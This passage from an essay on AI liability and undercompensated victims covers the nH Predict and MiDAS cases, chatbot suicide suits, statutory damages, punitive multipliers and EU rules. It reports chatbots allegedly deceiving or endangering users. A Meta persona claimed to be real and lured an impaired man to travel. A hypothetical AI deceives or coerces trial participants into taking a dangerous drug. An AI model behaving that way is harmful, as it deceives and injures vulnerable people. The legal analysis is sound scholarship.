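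The state eventually reversed tens of thousands of fraud findings. MiDAS remained in use, and in October 2022 the agency's director still referred to "upcoming changes" to it, according to the attorney general's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022).

### Care for elderly Medicare patients

nH Predict, the subject of a lawsuit, is another system used mainly on one group, in this case older people. The program estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. naviHealth developed it, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 for more than $1 billion. UnitedHealth's insurance business uses the program for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, government-funded plans that mostly cover older people.

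Former patients and their heirs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the program to cut off care that patients still needed. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the suit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's forecast. UnitedHealth says the program only guides its decisions.

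The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90 percent of their appeals but that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. If that is right, the insurer can save money on almost every wrongful denial. The company in the opening example pays for a fix once, but a better program would also make this insurer pay for more days of care. Liability therefore has to outweigh both the price of the program and the savings from wrongful denials to give the insurer a financial reason to fix the error.

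In 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed breach of contract claims to proceed but dismissed the other claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. According to a *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth still argues that Medicare law rules out the whole case, that patients should have finished the official appeal process first, and that they have sued the wrong party. The last argument shows why it matters which company developed a system and which used it, even when both have the same owner.

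In their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue that they are owed damages because UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict made them overpay for their insurance. This theory doesn't depend on lost earnings, so a retired cleaner and a retired banker with the same plan would have the same claim. But the damages may bear little relation to the harm. A patient who went home too early and fell would receive part of the price of the insurance, not compensation for the injury.

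The case was still far from a result in late 2026. In March a federal judge in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the program to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the court postponed the deadlines for gathering evidence and deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August, more than a year after the deadline for new defenses, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense that courts may not second-guess insurance prices filed with a regulator.

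Delay is a particular problem for old plaintiffs. In July 2026 two executors took over the claim of William Hull, one of the original patients. By September, five of the eight claims named in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) belonged to the estates of people who had died.

No court has found that UnitedHealth or naviHealth wronged these patients, and the company has paid them nothing. If the allegations are true, nH Predict almost fully meets the first two conditions, because the companies knew that the patients would be old and could decide how to use it for them without affecting younger customers. It is harder to show that low expected damages explain the companies' conduct, because an insurer saves money by shortening care for patients of any age.

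### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

Of the four cases, the suits over chatbots are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. Children have no earnings, and when a child dies, the family can often claim little for financial loss. Yet these cases have led to settlements, state lawsuits and changes to products.

The first prominent suit concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play celebrities or invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, alleging that the app had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent, Alphabet. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. She ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in its design, such as a lack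 of age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia formally ended the case in October. Her case was one of five that Character.AI agreed to settle, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report. The settlement amounts are not in the court records. As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company.

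Suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have not settled in the same way. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed the first such case in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). By June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue the company, more than 20 suits were pending against it, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

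Eight more states sued on October 14, alleging mainly that OpenAI had made false claims about safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints share long passages of text. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs, private plaintiffs also filed new suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by people who allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

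An October lawsuit resembles the opening example of the medical adviser. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT advised her on reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Parents in North Carolina are suing Google over its chatbot Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that they accuse Google of carelessly releasing a dangerous version. Their claim is against Google as the developer, although the school deployed the chatbot.

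### Why children's cases were not cheap

Damages for a child's death can be large even when lost earnings are low. Florida, where Garcia sued, lets parents recover for grief, and a jury can add punitive damages. Malpractice caps reduce many awards for children's deaths, but they would not usually apply to a chatbot company.

The recovery rate may also be unusually high, because a parent can often read a child's conversations with a chatbot. These records give a lawyer initial evidence, though they do not prove that the chatbot caused a death. Advocacy groups and specialist firms can apply what they learn in one case to later ones. A California court is also coordinating many of the suits against OpenAI, which lets families share some of the cost.

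The companies also stand to lose more than damages. The states are seeking penalties, senators have investigated apps like Character.AI, and parents may stop their children from using a product. In the opening example, suppose each of the ten injuries in B also had a 10 percent chance of causing a scandal that cost the company $5 million. Leaving the flaw in place would then cost an average of $5.6 million instead of $0.6 million, so the company would pay for the $4 million fix.

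Such costs depend on who the victim is, though not on the victim's income. A child's death can bring hearings and front-page stories, while few people may notice when a program shortens an old person's rehabilitation. So the chatbot cases refute a simple version of the argument, in which companies neglect whoever earns least. But companies may still neglect people who have low expected damages and also attract little public concern.

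### How the companies responded

Character.AI added messages that direct users to mental-health resources. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and before the settlement, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a ban that took full effect in late November. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the first suit over a teenager's death. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced these changes, but journalists, legislators and regulators were pressing the companies at the same time, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of damages alone.

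These changes show that a developer can protect one group more than another within the same product. Age limits reduce how many conversations children have and how risky each one is. A rule based on age does not protect an equally vulnerable adult.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, partly blaming its legal costs. Lawsuits were at most one of several causes, because the company's finances were poor even without them. It spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

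The bankruptcy could also weaken deterrence. The company listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million, so people injured by its app who had not settled may collect little. Companies in that position have less to lose from another lawsuit. This helps to explain why Garcia sued Google, which had made a $2.7 billion deal with the startup in 2024 and rehired its founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google replied that it did not make or distribute the app. The judge let the claims against Google continue, but the settlement left open how far a company that funds or supplies a developer is liable for the developer's product.

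### An older man's death

The death of Thongbue Wongbandue drew a different response. He was a retired man in New Jersey with cognitive impairments, which his family said followed a stroke. In 2025 he exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie," a chatbot that Meta developed and deployed. *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, The Decoder's account of a Reuters investigation, reports that the chatbot told him it was real and repeatedly invited him to visit. He fell on his way to meet it and died three days later.

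His family gave the messages to Reuters to warn others. Meta declined to comment on his death, and no lawsuit over it seems to have become public by late 2026. He was retired, so a claim would have included little or no lost income, and because he died after a fall, it would have been hard to show that the chatbot caused his death.

Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules, which permitted romantic conversations with children. After the reporters asked about this, Meta removed the passages on children. Reuters reported at the time that Meta had not changed the rules that let chatbots have romantic conversations with adults or give them false information.

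Meta thus changed the rules for children and left in place the ones that applied to Wongbandue. One would expect this if companies respond to lawsuits and public anger, but Meta may also have had good reasons to treat the groups differently. Most adults can choose whether to talk to a flirtatious chatbot, and Meta can estimate a user's age more easily than it can detect cognitive decline. But a rule that chatbots must never claim to be real people would protect impaired adults without requiring Meta to identify them.

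## Fixed sums, multipliers and other ways to raise the price of harm

If companies neglect some people because injuring them costs too little, courts or legislatures could make those injuries cost more. In the opening example, the company expects to pay $600,000 in total for ten injuries in group B, so it refuses to spend $4 million to prevent them. The table shows what different reforms would do.

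| Change for group B | Recovery rate | Average payment | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $600,000 | $0.6 million |
| Same awards as group A | 10% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Same recovery rate as group A | 40% | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| Both | 40% | $2 million | $8 million |

Only the last change makes the $4 million fix worthwhile. Blended tables and other changes to how courts calculate awards mainly affect the average payment. Larger awards would also attract more lawyers, so the second row probably understates the effect of equal awards. But the recovery rate would have to double, to 20 percent, for the company to break even on the fix.

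### How fixed sums work

Statutory damages are a sum the law sets for each violation or victim. Victims can claim it without proving how much they lost, so nobody has to estimate what a child would have earned, and an engineer and a cleaner receive the same amount.

Fixed sums also make some small claims worth bringing. Someone whose face a company scans without permission may have lost no money. A fixed $1,000 gives that person something to claim, and because the company owes each person it scanned the same sum, such claims are well suited to a class action.

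The best-known example of fixed damages is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, a victim can recover $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the actual loss if that is greater. The company may also have to pay for the victim's lawyers and expert witnesses. JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* reports that the law has led to thousands of proposed class actions in a decade.

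Many of these suits concern hourly workers who clock in with a fingerprint. One settlement would pay an estimated $964 to each worker who claims, whatever their wage, if a judge approves it in January 2027 (Levine, *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement*, 2026). The law can also reach developers. HireVue, which makes software that employers use to interview job applicants by video, agreed to pay $3.75 million, or about $150 per applicant (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026). Applicants who were out of work have the same claim as those who already had good jobs.

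The threat of such payments seems to have influenced some large companies. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under the Illinois law, and in November 2021 it announced it would shut down its face-recognition system. It gave broader reasons, including public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the cause.

Illinois also uses fixed sums to protect people with HIV, who may be reluctant to draw attention to themselves by suing. *410 ILCS 305/13* provides $2,000 for a careless breach of the state's AIDS confidentiality law and $10,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A newer civil rights law, *775 ILCS 60/20*, raises the lowest awards by setting a minimum of $4,000 per offense, and victims can still recover more if they prove financial loss or emotional pain.

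### Ruinous totals

A modest sum can become enormous when a company owes it many times over. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violated the biometric law every time it scanned a worker's finger, not just the first time. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion in a case covering as many as 9,500 current and former workers, according to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*.

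The Illinois legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person count as one violation. Each recovering once, 9,500 workers could receive at most $9.5 million in fixed damages if a company collected their fingerprints carelessly, or $47.5 million if it did so recklessly or intentionally. They could receive the same amount again if the company had also unlawfully passed the fingerprints on.

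In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already under way. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the court also treated the sums as maximums, so a judge may award less or nothing. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the ruling to reduce settlements. Judges can now avoid ruinous awards more easily, but companies can also expect to pay less for ordinary violations.

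Large totals are less useful against a company that cannot pay them. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service from photographs on the internet, lacked the money and insurance for a large cash settlement, according to the National Law Review, so it offered its victims a 23 percent stake in the company. An appeals court rejected the settlement in July 2026. Judge Hamilton (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims in shares, but objected to how the parties had reached a deal that gave far more money to residents of certain states. MLex's *Clearview AI settlement in US privacy case vacated on appeal* (2026) notes that people who belonged only to the nationwide group would have received the least. A state law with fixed sums can therefore make payments more equal within the state but widen the gap with people elsewhere.

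### Paying everyone who was put at risk

A fixed $1,000 for each of the ten injured people in group B would total only $10,000. But a legislature can make the sum payable to everyone a company wrongfully puts at risk. Suppose 50,000 people in group B use the medical adviser, and each is entitled to $1,000 if the company releases it with the flaw. If one in ten claims the money, the company owes $5 million, and the $4 million fix becomes worthwhile.

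However, a fixed sum may have little to do with the harm. If all 50,000 users claimed, the company would owe $50 million for a flaw that does $20 million of harm, and might spend too much on avoiding it. For liability to equal the harm, the sum would have to be $400 per user if everyone claimed and $4,000 if one in ten did. A legislature that sets a single figure for many kinds of violation cannot match it to the harm in each case.

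Businesses object more generally to paying people who were not hurt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2026) complains that Illinois courts have encouraged "no-injury lawsuits" under the biometric law. It adds that a recent state Supreme Court decision may curb them.

Federal courts already restrict fixed statutory damages, because the Constitution allows people to sue there only over a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals, and wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches. A jury awarded 8,185 of them more than $60 million in statutory and punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages. The rest had misleading alerts in their files,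 but no lender or landlord had seen the alerts.

Under this rule, most of the 50,000 users probably could not sue in federal court just because the medical adviser had endangered them. State courts need not follow the federal rule, so a state law could still let them sue there.

### Pirated books and companion chatbots

The largest payment by an AI developer under a fixed-sum law was for copying books. American copyright law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for each work a defendant copies unlawfully, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading books from pirate libraries. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

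If Anthropic had owed only the price of a $30 copy of each book, the total would have been about $14 million. With statutory damages, it risked owing at least $360 million and in theory as much as $72 billion. The settlement set the same amount for an obscure book as for a bestseller, although the sales their authors might have lost would have been very different.

But a fixed sum helps only people who meet the conditions for claiming it, and many authors received nothing. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but some were duplicates, and the settlement left out books that nobody had registered with the Copyright Office in time. Registration costs little, but authors who do not know about it lose the right to statutory damages.

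California has applied a similar approach to companion chatbots. Since January 2026, Senate Bill 243 has required companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, plus legal fees. The law is too new for there to be much evidence of its effects.

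The Iowa Legislature also set $1,000 per violation in a 2026 chatbot law, but only the state can collect the money. A Michigan bill would let children and their guardians sue over harmful chatbots and seek punitive damages, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. They could sue only if the child had suffered actual harm.

The $1,000 in California's law would make little difference after a death. If a similar law had covered Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired man who died after a Meta chatbot told him it was real, his family would have claimed actual damages instead. A court would then have valued his death in the usual way, counting little or no lost income. The family might still have benefited from the right to recover legal fees.

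### Equal sums for deaths

A fixed sum has to be large to protect people from death or serious injury. In group B, it would have to exceed $4 million per victim at the current recovery rate, or $1 million if the rate rose to 40 percent.

Alabama does not base damages for a death on the victim's income, but it does not fix a sum either. A jury that holds a company responsible for a wrongful death can award only punitive damages, even if the company was just careless. The jury bases the amount on how badly the company behaved and on the need to prevent such deaths, and it generally does not hear what the victim earned. The death of a retired person with no dependents, which might cost a company very little in New York, can therefore lead to a large award in Alabama.

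The rule also has disadvantages. A family that depended on the victim's wages may receive less than it lost if the company was only slightly careless. Companies and insurers cannot easily predict an award that depends on a jury's disapproval. Jurors still learn who died, and may be harsher on a company that killed someone they find sympathetic.

The September 11 fund combined equal sums with payments based on earnings. For each death it paid $250,000 for pain and suffering, plus $100,000 each for a surviving spouse and every dependent. It then added an estimate of lost income, ignoring earnings above the 98th percentile, and subtracted benefits such as life insurance. Awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged about $2.1 million. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later recommended paying the same amount for every death in any future program. When he distributed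 donations after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, he gave the family of each person killed about $2.2 million.

About 97 percent of eligible families claimed from the September 11 fund. They did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, and many had free help from volunteer lawyers. This is strong evidence that a simple process can reach nearly everyone. But taxpayers paid for the fund, and families who accepted its money gave up the right to sue the airlines, so the fund gave the airlines no additional reason to be careful.

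### Making the company pay the victim's lawyer

In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers no matter who wins. Under fee-shifting, the loser pays the winner's lawyers. Illinois's biometric law and California's chatbot law let a victim who wins recover legal fees from the defendant.

Fee-shifting could have persuaded a lawyer to take the malpractice case described earlier, which no lawyer wanted. The patient had a 90 percent chance of winning $200,000, but the case required $150,000 in expenses. If the law made a losing defendant pay these expenses and a $120,000 fee for the lawyer's time, the lawyer would have a 90 percent chance of earning $120,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $150,000, for an average profit of $93,000. After a win, the patient would keep the whole $200,000, and the company would pay $470,000 instead of $200,000.

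It therefore raises both the recovery rate and the amount a company pays per claim, and has the greatest effect on cases with low awards. It helps less when the outcome is uncertain. If the patient had only an even chance of winning, taking the case would lose the lawyer $15,000 on average, so the lawyer would still decline it. Lawyers may often decline AI cases for this reason while the law is unsettled, unless courts allow higher fees to cover the risk of losing.

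Fee-shifting can also work against poor victims if it applies to both sides. A patient who risks a $200,000 bill for the company's lawyers may not dare to sue, even with a 90 percent chance of winning. England traditionally makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, but since 2013 it has protected most personal injury claimants from this rule. Businesses might reply that protecting only one side encourages weak claims, particularly when a lawyer can earn a large fee from a claim worth $1,000.

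### The multiplier rule

Another approach is to accept that many victims will never recover and charge the company more when one does. Expected liability equals the harm done when:

**number of injuries × recovery rate × payment per successful claim = number of injuries × harm per injury**

Dividing both sides by the number of injuries and the recovery rate gives the multiplier rule that Polinsky and Shavell recommend:

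**payment per successful claim = harm per injury ÷ recovery rate**

In group B, each injury does $2 million of harm and one victim in ten recovers damages, so the company should pay $20 million per successful claim. It will then pay, on average, for all the harm it has done. In group A, where 40 percent of victims recover damages, it should pay $5 million per successful claim.

Courts would have several reasons to resist this. They would have to award four times as much to someone in B as to someone in A for the same injury, and the extra money would go to someone already fully compensated. They would also have to estimate the recovery rate. In medicine, researchers needed tens of thousands of hospital records to do this. Sharkey (2003) recounts in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* that Polinsky and Shavell suggested using road sensors to estimate the chance that a passing driver would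 notice a company secretly dumping waste at night.

Multiplying awards would also change the recovery rate. Lawyers who turned down people in B when the award was $600,000 would compete to represent them if it were $20 million. If the rate rose to 40 percent and courts kept awarding $20 million, the company would expect to pay $80 million, four times the harm.

The rule also produces the wrong total if the people who sue have worse injuries than those who do not, which is likely because lawyers prefer large cases. Multiplying an unusually large loss by ten would charge the company for nine more losses of that size, when the other losses were generally smaller.

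But a court could change the company's decision without applying the full multiplier, because any payment above $4 million per successful claim would make the fix worthwhile.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts would have to award the extra money as punitive damages, unless a legislature created another category of damages. The Supreme Court limited punitive awards in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case especially relevant to undervalued victims. The Campbells had sued State Farm, their car insurer, for refusing in bad faith to settle a claim against them. According to Sharkey, the trial court found that State Farm had for years directed fraudulent practices at "poor racial or ethnic minorities, women, and elderly individuals", who it believed were less likely to object or sue.

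This finding is direct evidence that a company chose its victims by their expected recovery rate. It does not show that State Farm considered how much each group would receive in court, and it concerned deliberate fraud rather than a failure to prevent accidents.

The trial court also found that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Multiplying the Campbells' $1 million in compensation by 50,000 would have produced $50 billion, an absurd sum because most other victims had lost far less. Utah's Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages. The United States Supreme Court struck it down as excessive and said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The Utah court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

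This limit affects group B more if its compensation is already low. With $2 million in compensation, punitive damages of nine times as much would bring the total to the $20 million that the multiplier rule requires. With $600,000, the most the company could owe is $6 million. That is still enough to justify the $4 million fix, but courts often award punitive damages well below nine times compensation. The American Enterprise reported that a California jury recently awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages to a young woman who had sued Meta and Google over their social media products. At that ratio, each successful claim in B would cost the company $1.2 million.

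Sharkey points out that the Supreme Court left room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect. This might help tenants or patients who never learn that a program made a mistake about them. It would be less useful to people who know they were hurt but cannot find a lawyer.

Punitive damages are also rare. In 1996 courts in large American counties awarded them in only 4.5 percent of the trials plaintiffs won. A plaintiff usually has to prove malice or recklessness, and a company that has never tested its product on people in B can say it did not know of the danger. Tying extra damages to what the company knew may discourage it from finding out. Ramakrishnan calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse" for the most advanced AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

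### Damages for people who did not sue

Sharkey proposes a new category, societal damages, to compensate people the defendant harmed who are not in court. If one person in group B sued, the company might pay $2 million to that person and $18 million for the nine others. The total is the same as under the multiplier rule, but the plaintiff would keep only the $2 million. The $18 million would go to the other victims if anyone can identify them, or to a fund that benefits people like them.

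Of the punitive damages proposals, Sharkey's societal damages best fit the problem of low recovery rates. Polinsky and Shavell's rule concentrates on injurers who escape detection, while Sharkey also counts people who know they were wronged but are too poor to sue, do not know their rights or feel ashamed. Someone deceived by a romantic chatbot might be among them. But if the court valued each injury in B at $600,000, the total would be only $6 million, so societal damages alone would not correct low awards.

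Sharkey starts from Iowa's law on punitive damages. An Iowa jury must say whether the defendant's conduct was aimed specifically at the plaintiff. If it was not, the plaintiff receives at most a quarter of the punitive damages after legal costs. The rest goes to a state fund that can pay for legal help for poor people, which could raise their recovery rate.

In one case, a nurse at the meat producer IBP suggested to a doctor that an injured worker, Kevin Wilson, was faking. The jury awarded Wilson $4,000 in compensation and $15 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $100,000. Iowa's Supreme Court agreed that $15 million was too much but allowed $2 million, partly because other injured workers had faced the same treatment. Wilson received $500,000 of it. Courts would probably not allow punitive damages of 500 times the compensation today. The fund also had practical problems,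 and sometimes learned from newspapers or television that it was owed money. A later Iowa law lets plaintiffs in certain trucking cases keep all their punitive damages, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Commercial Trucking Litigation Reform*.

In another Iowa case, the oil company Amoco searched an employee's credit card records to see whether he had really been ill. A federal appeals court rejected his $500,000 punitive award partly because he had not shown that the company did this to anyone else. People harmed by AI may find it easier to show that others were treated the same way, since one flawed program is often used to make decisions about thousands of people.

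After Sharkey's article appeared, the Supreme Court created a further obstacle by holding in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Zubrzycki (2020) notes that scholars have since tried to justify this rule. Sharkey's societal damages might escape it because they are meant to compensate, but a company would certainly argue that they are punitive damages under another name. Her suggestion of a second stage of the trial, with protections like those in a class action, would answer part of the objection but bring back some of the expense of class actions.

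### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, because no company could pay the damages from one. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages against developers when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

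Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking a dangerous drug. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that sum among the participants, who each receive $20 million on top of their compensation.

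The victims in such a case might well be poor, but the proposal would help them only indirectly, because the extra $2 billion reflects the danger to everyone else. A company whose system regularly misdiagnosed poor patients, with no chance of a wider disaster, would pay nothing extra. Weil's scheme also depends on people suing. If only ten of the hundred participants sued, the company would pay $200 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. In Weil's general formula, each plaintiff's share is proportional to their compensation, so an injury to a poor participant would also cost the company less than the same injury to a rich one.

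Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. The punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation, and courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a related post, adds that no court has based punitive damages on harm that never happened, and that courts typically use them when a defendant has done great harm but most of it is unlikely to lead to successful lawsuits. Harm to group B fits that description, so extending punitive damages to undervalued victims would be a smaller legal change than extending them to near misses.

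Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurers could notice risks that an optimistic company ignores. But an insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, so it would charge less for a product whose victims rarely sue.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge them fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. These fees would not depend on how many victims sued. The same method could in principle work for ordinary injuries, with every life counted equally, but Trout designed it for disasters that private insurers cannot cover.

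### When companies leave instead

A company that faces higher damages for injuring a group can also stop serving that group. Suppose the medical adviser earns $3 million from group B before liability. At today's expected liability of $0.6 million, the company keeps serving B and leaves the flaw in place. If expected liability rose to $8 million, either paying the damages or making the $4 million fix would cost more than the company earns from B, so it would stop serving B.

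Companies have reacted this way to the Illinois biometric law. Sony, for example, did not sell its robot dog Aibo in the state, because the dog recognizes faces. People can manage without a robot dog, but some people in group B may have no doctor if the medical adviser is withdrawn. Whether group B is better off without it depends on how much the program helps the users it doesn't harm. A company that looks only at its revenue will tend to undercount that benefit when those users have little money to pay for the program.

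## Regulation and public enforcement

A safety rule can protect people who would never sue. A regulator can order a company to fix a flaw before anyone is hurt, or fine it for leaving the flaw in place, regardless of how much the people at risk earn. If a regulator had made the company in the opening example fix its medical adviser for both groups, and had checked that it did, B would have been as safe as A.

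### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two approaches on four points:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands its product better than the regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that could not pay for all the harm it might do has too little to fear from a lawsuit, but a rule can still bind it.
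- **The chance of a suit.** A company that expects to escape lawsuits has little reason to be careful unless a rule requires it.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts act only after an injury, while a regulator also has to check companies that never hurt anyone.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI developers to know much more about their systems than regulators do, which favors liability, but low recovery rates favor regulation. Victims are sometimes the best source of information about harm, since a pedestrian hit by a car knows it at once. But a tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program may suspect nothing, while a regulator with access to thousands of decisions could find a pattern of errors.

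Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out how much the chance of a suit matters. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the company minimizes x + p(x)h. But victims sue only with probability q, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, y. So it instead minimizes:

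**x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)**

If q is below 1 or y is below h, the company takes too little care. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator knows only the average harm across companies, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

A simplified example with invented figures shows the result. Two developers each sell a medical adviser. Without precautions, the riskier product will injure ten people and the safer one will injure one, at $2 million per injury. For either product, a basic check costs $500,000 and prevents half the expected harm, while a full test costs $4 million and prevents all of it. Ideally the riskier product would get the full test and the safer one the basic check, but the regulator cannot tell which product is riskier. The table shows the combined cost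 of precautions and remaining harm for both products, assuming strict liability and full compensation for anyone who recovers damages.

| Recovery rate | Liability alone | Basic check required, plus liability | Full test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (as in group A) | $6 million | $5.5 million | $8 million |
| 10% (as in group B) | $12.5 million | $12 million | $8 million |

At 40 percent, the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier developer run the full test, so the regulator can require little and leave the rest to liability. At 10 percent, the riskier developer would do only the basic check, so the regulator does better to require the full test from both, although this wastes money on the safer product.

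Shavell proves a general version of this. If the chance of a suit is low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. If the chance is higher but still below 100 percent, using both is best, often with a laxer rule than regulation alone would need. So the people who sue least need the strictest rules, and a regulator that relies on lawsuits to make up for laxer rules will protect them too little. Low awards strengthen this conclusion, because awarding $600,000 for a $2 million injury weakens the company's incentive as much as cutting the recovery rate from 10 to 3 percent.

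The model assumes that companies obey the rules, but in practice a regulator has to check that they do. In the opening example, the company expects to pay $0.6 million if it leaves the flaw in place for B, so the expected fine has to exceed $3.4 million to make the $4 million fix worthwhile. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching the company, a fine of $7 million is enough. If the chance is 2%, the fine has to exceed $170 million.

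Fines can also make up for low awards. If a court awards $600,000 for an injury that caused $2 million in harm, the state could fine the company the other $1.4 million. The company would then pay for the whole loss, although the victim would still receive only $600,000.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly protects some of the groups this argument concerns. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

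The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful intentions, so it might apply to a chatbot that persuades a cognitively impaired man to travel to meet it. But the ban targets manipulation, and a developer that tested its medical adviser less thoroughly on poor patients would probably not violate it, because the developer would not be using poverty to change the patients' behavior.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems address the problem more directly. These systems include many that assess people for welfare benefits, jobs or credit. Their developers must use data that adequately represent the people the system is meant for and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. The developer of a system like Michigan's MiDAS would have these duties no matter how little claimants could win in court.

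These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. Until those dates, developers of these systems can mostly ignore the parts of the Act that would help people in group B the most.

The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can act without a complaint from a victim. But the strictest duties for these models concern large-scale dangers, so a model that gives bad medical advice in one minority language may not be a priority. National authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems,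 and some will probably be more active than others.

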